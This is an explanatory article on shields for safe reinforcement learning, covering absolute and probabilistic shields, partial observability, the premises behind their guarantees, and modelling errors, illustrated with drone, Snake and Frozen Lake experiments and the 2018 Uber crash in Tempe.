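# Shielding in reinforcement learning when the safety model or the observations are wrong

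## What is a shield, and what does it guarantee?

A shield is a component that restricts or overrides a reinforcement-learning agent's actions so that a stated safety property holds. Engineers compute it in advance from a formal model of the agent's surroundings, and it runs alongside the agent both during learning and afterwards. Shields come from the study of reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents. The guarantee is appealing largely because it does not depend on how the agent works. The property holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody can analyse, or has not learned anything yet, because only actions that pass the shield take effect. But the guarantee is proved for the model, so it holds in the world only if the model fits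 the world and the shield has the right information about the current state.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The agent has to try actions, including harmful ones, to discover what they do, and it learns nothing from a penalty for crashing until it has crashed. Training does not guarantee safety either. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) that an agent that follows its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action.

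The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed probability for each next state given the current state and the chosen action. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. The drone can fly north, east, south or west, but a southwest wind sometimes pushes it off course. If it flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B. The model behind a shield, called its safety model, can be much smaller than a full description of the task. For example, the modeller can leave out temperature and the delivery address because they don't affect collisions.

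A safety specification states formally that something bad must never happen. In the drone example, the drone must not fly into a building, so the cells occupied by buildings, 5A and 5B, are the unsafe states. Specifications can also involve time, as in "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". A standard construction turns such a rule into a small automaton and combines it with the model, so that following the rule again means avoiding certain states. Technically, a specification is a safety specification if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually delivers its package" is not a safety specification, because after any finite number of steps the delivery could still happen later. The collision rule doesn't require delivery, so a drone that never takes off satisfies it.

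### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions permitted in the current state, and the agent chooses from that list. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, but replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

The choice between them is mostly practical. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, even with an agent that has finished learning, but it complicates training. When the shield replaces an action, the reward comes from the substitute, so the designer has to decide how to score the action the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the substitute's reward. Either way, the shield has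 to stay on after training, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids the unsafe action, and sharing the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

### Computing an absolute shield

An absolute shield rules out the bad event altogether. To compute one, the designer discards the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent in a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the opponent then picks the worst possible outcome for the agent. If the drone flies north from 3A, the opponent can place it in 3B or, with a gust, in 4B, however rare the gust is.

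The computation starts by marking the unsafe states and works backwards from them. It then marks every state in which each action open to the agent leaves the opponent at least one reply that leads to a marked state. Cell 4A is marked in the first round. In the part of the model that the article works through, the drone in 4A can fly north or east. North leads to 4B or, with the wind, to 5B. East leads to 5A or 5B, both of which are building cells. The opponent can therefore send the drone into 5B whichever way it flies. The next round marks the states from which the opponent can force a crash in two moves, the round after that marks those from which it can force one in three, and the procedure stops when a round adds no new states. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

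The states left unmarked form the winning region. From each one, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the opponent does, and the shield permits exactly those actions. 4A is open air but lies outside the winning region, so the shield keeps the drone out of it.

Unlike a simple check on the next step, a shield plans ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100 before the valve can be closed again. The shield, computed from this description using a game with 602 states, prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that is not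 in the specification.

They also prove that shields built this way have two properties in any environment that conforms to the model. The first is correctness, meaning that no run violates the specification, whatever the agent proposes, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The second is minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action creates a real chance of a later violation whatever the agent does afterwards. A less strict shield would therefore be wrong in at least one environment that the model allows.

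### Accepting some risk

Absolute safety often can't be guaranteed. If another aircraft may behave erratically, or an actuator may fail, the opponent in the game can always force a collision and the winning region may be empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore restores the probabilities that the game leaves out. A probabilistic shield computes the risk of each action and blocks those that are too risky.

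In Könighofer and colleagues' version, the designer chooses a horizon of h steps and a risk threshold ε. An action's risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most ε, and the winning region becomes the set of states with at least one permitted action. The horizon might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Without a horizon, a small risk that recurs at every step would add up to near certainty, and the shield would be almost as restrictive as an absolute one.

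A dynamic program finds the risks by working outwards from short horizons to long ones. Write x(c, h) for the lowest achievable probability of a crash within h steps from cell c. For the two moves considered at 4A,

x(4A, h) = min { p · x(5A, h−1) + (1−p) · x(5B, h−1),  p · x(4B, h−1) + (1−p) · x(5B, h−1) },

where the first expression belongs to flying east and the second to flying north. The building cells have x = 1 at every horizon, so flying east means a certain crash. Flying north carries a risk of 1 − p from the wind, plus p times whatever risk remains at 4B. Take p = 0.95 and look one step ahead: the risk of flying north is 0.05. A shield with that horizon and ε = 0.05 permits the move, whereas an absolute shield would not have let the drone into 4A at all.

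Some probabilistic shields judge an action's risk relative to the other available actions instead of using a fixed threshold. Jansen and colleagues block an action if its risk is too many times greater than that of the safest action in the same state. They use a relative rule because it always allows the safest action, even when every action is dangerous and a fixed threshold could block them all. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a fixed threshold and falls back on the least risky actions when none meets it.

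### One action and a whole run

Even with a perfect model, a drone whose shield has a threshold of 0.05 can crash on more than 5% of its missions. The calculated risk of an action assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on, but nothing forces the agent to do so. At the next step, the shield recalculates the risk under the same assumption and can allow another risky action.

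*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states. In each of the first two, the agent can take or skip a gamble that ends badly with probability 0.1. In the third, the gamble is unavoidable. Gambling in the first state and skipping it in the second carries a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a fixed threshold of 0.2 allows the first gamble. If the agent survives and reaches the second state, the risk of gambling there is also 0.19, so the shield allows it again. An agent that takes both optional gambles ends badly with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the threshold.

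Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving a similar example, but accept it. They argue that a shield that remembered past risk would tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and would restrict the agent because of risks it had already survived. A shield that blocked every risky action would often leave the agent with no allowed actions, even though safe policies exist. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a memoryless shield for tractability.

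How bad can it get? Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, answer this for shields with a fixed threshold, which they write as λ. If the shield always sees the true state, the run starts in a state with at least one permitted action, and the agent never gets stuck in a state without one, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n' steps is at most

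1 − (1 − λ)^n'.

A permitted action has a risk of at most λ, so the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − λ. Since the agent never gets stuck, that state also has a permitted action, and the same bound applies to the next step. The probability of staying safe for n' steps is therefore at least (1 − λ)^(n').

With λ = 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound is about 64%. To reduce it to 5% over the same 20 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0026. These upper bounds hold even for an agent that always takes the riskiest permitted action, and an ordinary agent with a penalty for crashing may do far better. In the three-state example, the bound is 48.8%, while the true worst case is 27.1%. No tighter general bound exists, because Scarbro and colleagues give a two-state system that reaches it exactly. In that system, the agent can stay safe forever, but the shield also permits an action that fails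 with probability λ, and a careless agent can repeat that action at every step. The number of steps the shield looks ahead does not enter the formula, so a longer horizon does not improve the general guarantee, though it may help in a particular system. At λ = 0, the bound is zero. No such bound holds for relative thresholds, since even the safest action in a state may be very dangerous.

An absolute shield enforces its limit on the whole run without interfering with any safe agent, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in every MDP when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. In their counterexample, for a limit of 0.5, a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. An agent stays within the limit if it would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms, but not if it would take it in both. The shield observes only the room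 the coin picked. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by attaching a risk budget to the state. With each action, the agent must declare how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. In the coin-flip example, the agent can assign its whole budget to one room and none to the other. In the three-state example, with a budget of 0.2, an agent that takes the first gamble has at most 0.11 left if it survives, which is too little for the second gamble because that needs 0.19. These rules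 keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state over the whole run within the initial budget.

The difference matters in practice, at least on small benchmarks. Heck and colleagues tested shields on a drone-delivery grid they designed, using an agent that ignored safety. Without a shield, the agent reached a bad state with probability 0.24. With the limit on that probability set at 0.2, a memoryless shield that judges each action against the safest one changed nothing. An absolute shield cut the risk to zero but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. They also built up a shield from logged histories, checking the limit for the whole run at each addition. This shield kept the risk at 0.2 and permitted 66% of the agent's choices. It needed far more memory than the simple shields, but still under 500 megabytes.

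### When the state is hidden

So far the shield has had access to the system's true state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), that state is hidden, and the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. The agent can use its past actions and observations to form a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. For example, if the drone's position sensor cannot distinguish 3A from 4A, its belief might be 90% for 3A and 10% for 4A.

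The belief support is the set of states that the belief does not rule out, here 3A and 4A, without the percentages. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields on these sets. Updating a belief support after an action and an observation requires knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not how likely they are. This is enough for absolute safety, which forbids an unsafe outcome whether its chance is 10% or 90%. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could follow lies in the winning region, which now consists of belief supports instead of single states.

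### The drone under a shield

Könighofer and colleagues report two demonstrations with the delivery drone, both on simulated grids whose dangers the shield's model describes. In the first, a second drone shares the airspace, and the shield treats it as an opponent trying to collide. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided, during or after training. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but the shielded agent learned the task in a fraction of the time because it only had to learn the delivery.

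In the second demonstration, wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%, in a direction that varies from cell to cell. The shields look 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest route, a narrow passage close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero. The zero-threshold shield made it fly all the way around the buildings, which reduced its reward.

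Pranger and Könighofer found much the same on two other small grids. On a slippery path beside lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few accidents during training, while an unshielded agent kept having them even after it learned to collect a reasonable reward. On a grid with a patrolling pursuer, the shielded agent persistently got away, which the unshielded agent never learned to do. Their software generates the safety model directly from the code that defines the grid, so the two agree by construction. For environments without such a translation, they call building a faithful model "a formidable challenge" and say it is one reason reinforcement-learning practitioners have made little use of shields.

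## What does the guarantee assume, and which errors leave it standing?

A shield's guarantee is conditional on six premises:

1. The model labels every unsafe state as unsafe.
2. The model contains every transition that can really occur.
3. The model's probabilities are right (probabilistic shields only).
4. Whatever the modeller left out or merged makes no difference to safety.
5. The shield receives the true state in time to act on it.
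6. The environment carries out the action that the shield approved.

The run must also start in the winning region, because a shield can keep a system there but isn't guaranteed to bring it in from outside.

Some authors state these premises formally, while others concede them in passing. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the designer has a simplified model that is "conservative with respect to the behavior of the real MDP", meaning that every sequence of actions and observations the real system can produce is also possible in the model. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues concede that a shield won't keep the agent out of a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless, and that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, define a "compatible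 environment" as one that conforms to the shield's assumptions and comes with a translation of its states and actions into the shield's terms. Without compatibility, they write, "no safety guarantee can be provided".

Shielding usually requires the designer to know the safety-relevant dynamics. This is a strong requirement and, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), one that is "seldom met in practice".

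### Simplification, delay and disobedient actuators

The fourth premise fails if the model omits the drone's battery charge and an empty battery makes the drone fall. Modellers also merge states, for example by treating all positions within a grid cell as one. Merging preserves the guarantee if the merged state keeps every transition of every position in it and counts as unsafe if any of those positions is unsafe.

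When positions and speeds vary continuously, it is hard to check that the safety model includes every real transition. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) divides the continuous states into cells, simulates the system from evenly spaced points and records which cells it reaches. This can miss a transition that occurs only from states between those points, so the resulting shield is "not necessarily safe", although it was statistically safe in the paper's experiments. A more cautious method, which computes an over-approximation (a model with every real transition and possibly some unreal ones), was effective but did not scale.

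The fifth premise fails if the state information arrives late, even if it is accurate. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, designed shields for a known worst-case delay. If information arrives three steps late, the shield has the state from three steps ago and the actions taken since, and it must allow for every state the system could have reached. In the driving simulator CARLA, the shield controlled one of two cars approaching an intersection. It braked earlier when delays were longer, and it avoided a collision in every scenario tested. Longer delays also made the shield slower to compute. For a pedestrian crossing, the computation took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

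A designer can sometimes handle violations of the sixth premise by including them in the model. For instance, the model can treat a motor ignoring a command as one possible outcome of the action. Feng and colleagues do something similar for a train that has to stop before a fixed point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Their shield assumes the weakest braking consistent with its current bounds on θ and φ, and measurements tighten those bounds over time. For example, a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If θ could be as low as 0.8 and φ as high as 0.1, the same command might produce braking of only 0.7 metres per second squared, so the shield must allow about 286 metres.

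### When a premise is false

If a premise is false, the theorem no longer applies, and the system's real risk may be anything from zero to certainty.

Suppose the modeller doesn't know about the wind at cell 4A, so the model assumes that a drone flying north from there always arrives in 4B. If 4B is in the winning region, 4A now is too, and the shield lets the drone enter 4A and fly north. The shield and its proof are the same whatever the real wind and delivery route are, but the effect on safety depends on both. If the route never goes through 4A, the mistake has no effect. If the drone does fly north from 4A, it crashes into 5B on 5% of those flights if a gust blows 5% of the time, and on all of them if the gust always blows.

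A crash shows that the guarantee is false only if every premise held, in which case there must be a mistake in the proof or the software. If a shielded drone crashes because of a gust that the model left out, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that crash. A long record without accidents doesn't show that the premises hold, because the danger missing from the model may not have come up.

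The same problem arises throughout reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from specifications. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) note in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that the standard method counts a controller as wrong only if the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails. Once an assumption fails, the controller may do anything. They imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane appears, the system could stop serving every plane and still be formally correct.

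Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a game that includes this rule. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game moves to a "paradise state", where the agent's side has won whatever happens next. Without such a rule, the opponent could win by making moves that the model excludes. But every action wins in the paradise state, so the shield then permits everything. In their water tank example, suppose the pipe delivers three litres a second instead of at most two. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres. One second later the level is 96, which the model rules out, and a shield that tracks the level stops restricting the valve. Closing the valve immediately would still prevent an overflow, but the theorem does not require the shield to close it.

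The proof shows that the system cannot reach an unsafe state before the environment departs from the model. Sometimes both happen at once, as when an unmodelled gust blows a drone straight into a building.

The guarantee can also lapse without causing a safety violation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power in their driving models. In the pedestrian experiments, the system still occasionally entered states in which the shield permitted no action, although the car never violated the safety specification. Such states should be unreachable if the model covers every transition. The researchers attribute these cases to errors from converting continuous motion into discrete steps.

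### Missing and extra transitions

Some modelling errors leave the guarantee fully intact. Carr and colleagues establish which ones for shields that track belief supports in a POMDP. They compare the true system with a partial model that has the right states, starting distribution and observation probabilities, but may have the wrong transitions and rewards. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and P′(s′ | s, a) for the probability in the model. The model preserves the graph if the two agree about which transitions are possible:

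P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇔ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

It over-approximates the true transitions if the implication holds from left to right:

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇒ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

They prove one theorem for each case. An "avoid" specification requires that the probability of reaching a bad state be zero. A shield computed for such a specification carries over to the true system if the model over-approximates its transitions. A "reach-avoid" specification also requires that the agent reach a goal with probability one, and for this the theorem requires the model to preserve the graph exactly. Neither theorem needs correct probabilities. (One sentence in the paper's prose reverses the condition for avoid specifications, asking that every transition in the model exist in reality. The definition and the theorem have it the right way round.)

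The reason is easiest to see when the shield knows the exact state. Let post(s, a) be the set of states to which action a can really lead from s, let post′(s, a) be the corresponding set in the model, and let W be the winning region computed from the model. The shield permits a only if post′(s, a) lies inside W. If the model over-approximates reality, then

post(s, a) ⊆ post′(s, a) ⊆ W.

The real next state is therefore also in W, where the shield again permits at least one action. Since W contains no unsafe state, a run that starts in W never reaches one. If the model lacks a real transition, the first inclusion fails, and the drone may leave W even though the shield permitted its action.

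The gust at 4A illustrates both errors. If the gust is real and the model omits it, the shield lets the drone fly into danger. If the model includes the gust but 4A is sheltered, the shield keeps the drone out of a cell from which it could safely fly north. The extra transition restricts the drone and may reduce its reward, but it doesn't make the drone less safe. Similarly, labelling a safe cell unsafe makes the shield block actions it could have permitted, but labelling an unsafe cell safe can lead to a crash.

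However, a model can be too pessimistic. A model in which any action can lead to any state over-approximates every system with those states and actions, but if even one state is unsafe, its winning region is empty and the shield is useless. A designer therefore wants few extra transitions and no missing ones, but data alone cannot show that none are missing. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible. For example, a gust with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent trials. Ruling out an unseen transition requires a further assumption, such as a known minimum probability for every possible transition.

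Extra transitions can make a probabilistic shield underestimate risk. The probabilities of an action's outcomes must sum to 1, so adding a safe outcome that can't actually happen can lower the calculated probability of a crash. Suppose that flying north from 4A has an actual 5% risk of hitting 5B, but the model wrongly gives the drone a 40% chance of staying put and scales down the other outcomes to fit. The calculated one-step risk falls to 3%, so a shield with a threshold of 0.03 approves the action despite its actual risk of 5%.

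### Why reaching a goal takes more

An extra transition in the model can invalidate a guarantee of reaching a goal, because the shield may rely on an exit that doesn't exist. Suppose the drone can enter a courtyard but not leave it, while the model includes a rare updraft that can carry it out towards its destination. In the model, a drone that keeps trying will eventually catch the updraft with probability one, however rare it is, because the chance of n failures in a row shrinks towards zero as n grows. The shield therefore lets the drone into the real courtyard, where it stays forever without delivering its package. The avoid guarantee still holds because the drone never crashes.

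The shields that Carr and colleagues use come from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020), which defines the winning region differently for the two kinds of specification. For an avoid specification, the agent only needs to be able to stay in the region forever. For a reach-avoid specification, every belief support in the region must also have a path to the goal that the agent can follow without risking leaving the region. In the courtyard, the only such path runs through the imaginary updraft. Missing transitions are dangerous here as well, because a real gust that the model omits could blow the drone into the courtyard.

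Reaching the goal also depends on the agent, which could circle forever in safe airspace. Junges and colleagues therefore require the agent to be fair, meaning that if a situation recurs infinitely often, the agent takes every permitted action in it infinitely often. An agent that gives each permitted action a fixed, nonzero chance is fair, and they note that most reinforcement-learning policies qualify. They drop this requirement when the agent only has to avoid unsafe states.

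Even then, the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent may take to reach its goal. In one of Carr and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent on a grid must reach an escape door while evading a faster robot. An agent choosing at random from the actions its shield permitted had only an 8% chance of reaching the door, compared with about 1% without a shield. Episodes normally ended after 100 steps, whereas the guarantee covers runs of unlimited length.

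The table below shows how each kind of error affects the guarantee. "Silent" means that the theorem no longer bounds the risk, though the risk may still be low.

| Premise | Error | Consequence for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for unsafe states | Safe state labelled unsafe | Stands, with fewer permitted actions |
| | Unsafe state labelled safe | Silent |
| Every real transition in the model | Extra transition | Stands for avoid specifications, with fewer permitted actions; silent for reach-avoid specifications and probabilistic shields |
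| | Missing transition | Silent |
| Correct probabilities | Right transitions, wrong probabilities | Stands for absolute shields; silent for probabilistic shields unless the calculated risks are at least as high as the true ones |
| Simplification preserves what matters for safety | Merged state keeps all transitions and dangers of its members | Stands for avoid specifications, with fewer permitted actions |
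| | Model omits a feature that affects danger | Silent |
| True state, in time | State is wrong or late | Silent, unless the shield allows for every state the system may be in |
| Approved action takes effect | Actuator does something else | Silent, unless the model includes this as an outcome |
| Start in the winning region | Run starts outside it | Silent |
| Fair agent (reach-avoid only) | Agent neglects some permitted actions forever | Avoidance stands; silent about reaching the goal |

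## What happens when the model leaves out a danger?

A safety model can leave out a danger in three ways. It may lack a transition that occurs, such as the drone's move from 4A into 5B when the gust carries it. It may have every transition but label a dangerous state safe, for instance because the map was made before the building went up. Or it may have no symbol for the danger, as when a model that records only the drone's own position cannot represent a second drone.

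Once noticed, a missing transition or an incorrect label is easy to fix. Adding a new kind of object is harder, because the model then needs a state for every combination of the old state and the object's position. On a grid of 25 cells, a second drone turns 25 states into 625. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) estimates this growth for a two-snake version of the computer game Snake, played in a maze. Each further opponent can multiply the number of states by lⁿ, where l is the length of a snake and n is the number of junctions it can reach within the shield's horizon. For a snake of length 10 and three junctions, the factor is 1,000. A designer could avoid the extra states by treating every cell the other object might enter as unsafe, but for a second drone that could close most of the airspace.

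### Removing the gust

If the designer deletes the gust at 4A from the drone's model, flying north in the model leads only to 4B. As long as the drone can stay safe after reaching 4B, the recomputed winning region includes 4A, and the shield permits the flight north.

Deleting that one transition also affects the neighbouring cells. From 3A, flying east leads to 4A or, with the wind, to 4B. A shield computed from the full model blocks that move because 4A lies outside the winning region, but one computed from the reduced model allows it, which opens a route past the buildings.

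If the real gust blows on 5% of flights north from 4A, independently each time, the probability of at least one crash in ten passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

After 14 passes, a crash is more likely than not. A stricter risk threshold would not help, because without the gust in the model, the calculated one-step risk of flying north is zero. Even a probabilistic shield with a threshold of zero allows it. The guarantee for absolute shields still holds if the model has extra transitions, but not if it is missing real ones. Carr and colleagues note that if a model is looser than their theorems allow, it is generally impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantees.

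The model could instead include the gust but label 5B as open air. If it also contains a safe way onward from 5B, the shield again permits the flight north from 4A. It also lets the drone fly east from 4B into the building, which causes a crash nearly every time, compared with one time in twenty for the flight north. A post-shield could even send the drone to 5B when it replaces a blocked action.

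### A robot that slides too far

Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, tested what happens when the environment changes and the shield's model does not. They modified Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Their grid had 100 tiles, including 16 holes, and the robot's movement was never random. At first, each action moved the robot one tile. Then the ice became slippery and the same action moved it two tiles, until the ice later returned to normal.

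Their shield was simpler than the ones described so far. It had the correct positions of the holes, but it predicted the robot's movement with a small neural network and looked only one step ahead. It blocked an action if the predicted tile was a hole. When its predictions failed, it collected 1,000 new samples and retrained the network. The researchers ran 50 trials of 700 episodes each and changed the ice after episode 350. (Their descriptions of the slippery phase disagree about whether it lasted 150 or 200 episodes.)

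The shielded robot never fell into a hole while the model was right, but it began to fall after the change. For example, if a hole lies two tiles to the robot's right, the outdated model predicts that moving right will take the robot to the tile before the hole, so the shield permits the move and the robot slides into the hole. Most falls happened in the episodes just after the change, and they became rarer as the network adapted.

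Over the tests, the unshielded agent reached unsafe states at a rate of 0.77%, compared with 0.0156% for the shielded agent. The shield was still worth having, but this comparison probably makes a shield with a wrong model look better than it is, because it includes the first 150 episodes, when the shield's model was accurate and the unshielded agent often fell. The shield recovered only because its network kept learning. A shield computed once from a fixed model would have kept making the same mistake until someone replaced the model.

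The researchers' addition, Fear Field, forbids tiles near the holes whenever the model has recently made a wrong prediction. The forbidden zone is as wide as the error. If the robot lands one tile further than predicted, every tile within a distance of one from a hole is forbidden. In the example above, the tile before the hole is now forbidden, so the shield blocks the move even though its model is still wrong. The zone disappears after 800 consecutive steps of correct predictions.

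This reduced the rate of unsafe states to 0.00179%, and in 60% of the trials the robot never fell. The researchers attribute the remaining falls to inaccuracies in the retrained network. The method also can't prevent a fall on the first slide, because the zone appears only after a wrong prediction. With the extra caution, the robot often could not use the path it had learned and took longer to find another. In 2 of the 50 trials, it never settled on a successful policy after the ice returned to normal, because it kept falling and could not collect the data needed to correct its model.

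### What does an agent learn behind a shield?

When a shield misses a danger, the only protection left is what the agent itself has learned to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues measured how well agents learn to avoid danger when they train with a shield. In their version of Snake, a player wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield blocked moves with too high a risk of collision. The agents trained for 270,000 steps using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and had the current policy play 1,000 games without a shield.

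In these games, agents trained with a shield collided more often than agents trained without one. An ordinary shield blocks a dangerous move before it can lead to a penalty, so the network never learns to rate the move as bad. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also tried "informed" shields, which penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked move. For a cautious agent that concentrated on apples, a strict informed shield reduced collisions considerably, but training without a shield still worked better. The researchers suggest that the agent may find it harder to connect the penalty with a collision because an informed shield penalizes moves that might lead to one several steps later.

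They reported full results for a second agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. The table shows how many of 1,000 games it won at the end of training. The agent can lose without a collision, because the opponent can also win by eating its apples first.

| Training | Wins with no shield | Wins with a strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
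| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

The four agents did about equally well with the shield on, but without it, the agent that had trained behind an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the one that had trained with no shield.

Carr and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They trained agents on six small grid tasks with hidden states and counted violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. In their switch-off experiments, the shield ran for the first 1,000 episodes, and then they either removed it at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. Agents that never had a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. The averages were 1,867 and 502 with a sudden switch-off, and 27 and 5 with a gradual one.

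The Snake policies could not learn from the games they played without a shield, whereas Carr and colleagues' agents kept training while the shield was being phased out or after it was removed. During a gradual switch-off, an agent occasionally takes a dangerous action and receives the penalty, but the shield still blocks most of its mistakes. The unshielded agents in the two experiments also performed very differently. In Snake, they learned to play well and had many collisions to learn from. In the grid tasks, rewards were rare and the state was hidden, so unshielded agents often failed to learn the task at all, and agents that started with a shield had a large advantage. The results are compatible if a shield helps an agent find a good policy but the agent needs some experience without it to learn what the shield was preventing.

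Neither study examined a shield that stays on but misses one danger. If the agent receives a penalty for that danger during training, it can learn from the penalty to avoid it. If the danger appears only after training, the agent has no experience of it and may have learned to go close to other hazards because the shield always stopped it in time.

### Does reward draw agents towards the gaps?

An agent that maximises reward will use a dangerous shortcut if the shield permits it and the expected penalty is small enough. Suppose the drone loses one point for each step and 100 points for a crash. If the unmodelled gust blows 5% of the time, flying through 4A has an expected penalty of 5 points. Counting only these penalties, the drone gains from the route if it saves more than five steps. If the reward function also omits the danger, the agent has no reason to avoid the shortcut. It can then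 crash much more often in operation than an agent that moves at random and rarely comes near 4A.

The experimental evidence for this is indirect. In the windy drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, agents whose shields accepted a little risk flew between the buildings, but the model included that risk. In the Snake study, the agent with a reward for cutting off its opponent learned to rely on that tactic under all three shields, although it meant staying close to the other snake. The reward encouraged the tactic, and the shield removed much of the risk. A direct test would delete a danger from a shield's model, leave it in the environment, and compare how often agents with different rewards run into it.

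### A death on a road in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had no synthesised shield, but the case is relevant because its software could not represent pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is common behaviour. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the consequences almost second by second.

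The software predicted an object's path partly from its type and partly from its past movement. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. In this case, it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted at some moments that she would stay where she was and at others that she would travel along the next lane.

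The crash was partly a failure of perception, but the software's treatment of unknown objects made it worse. It treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were already in the car's path. A cautious model would allow an unknown object to move in any physically possible direction. This would cause more unnecessary braking, which Uber was already trying to limit. When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced because of false alarms.

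Uber's staff knew that people sometimes crossed the road between junctions, but the software did not account for this. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers had occasionally met people crossing this way and were trained for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk and to keep an object's movement record when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

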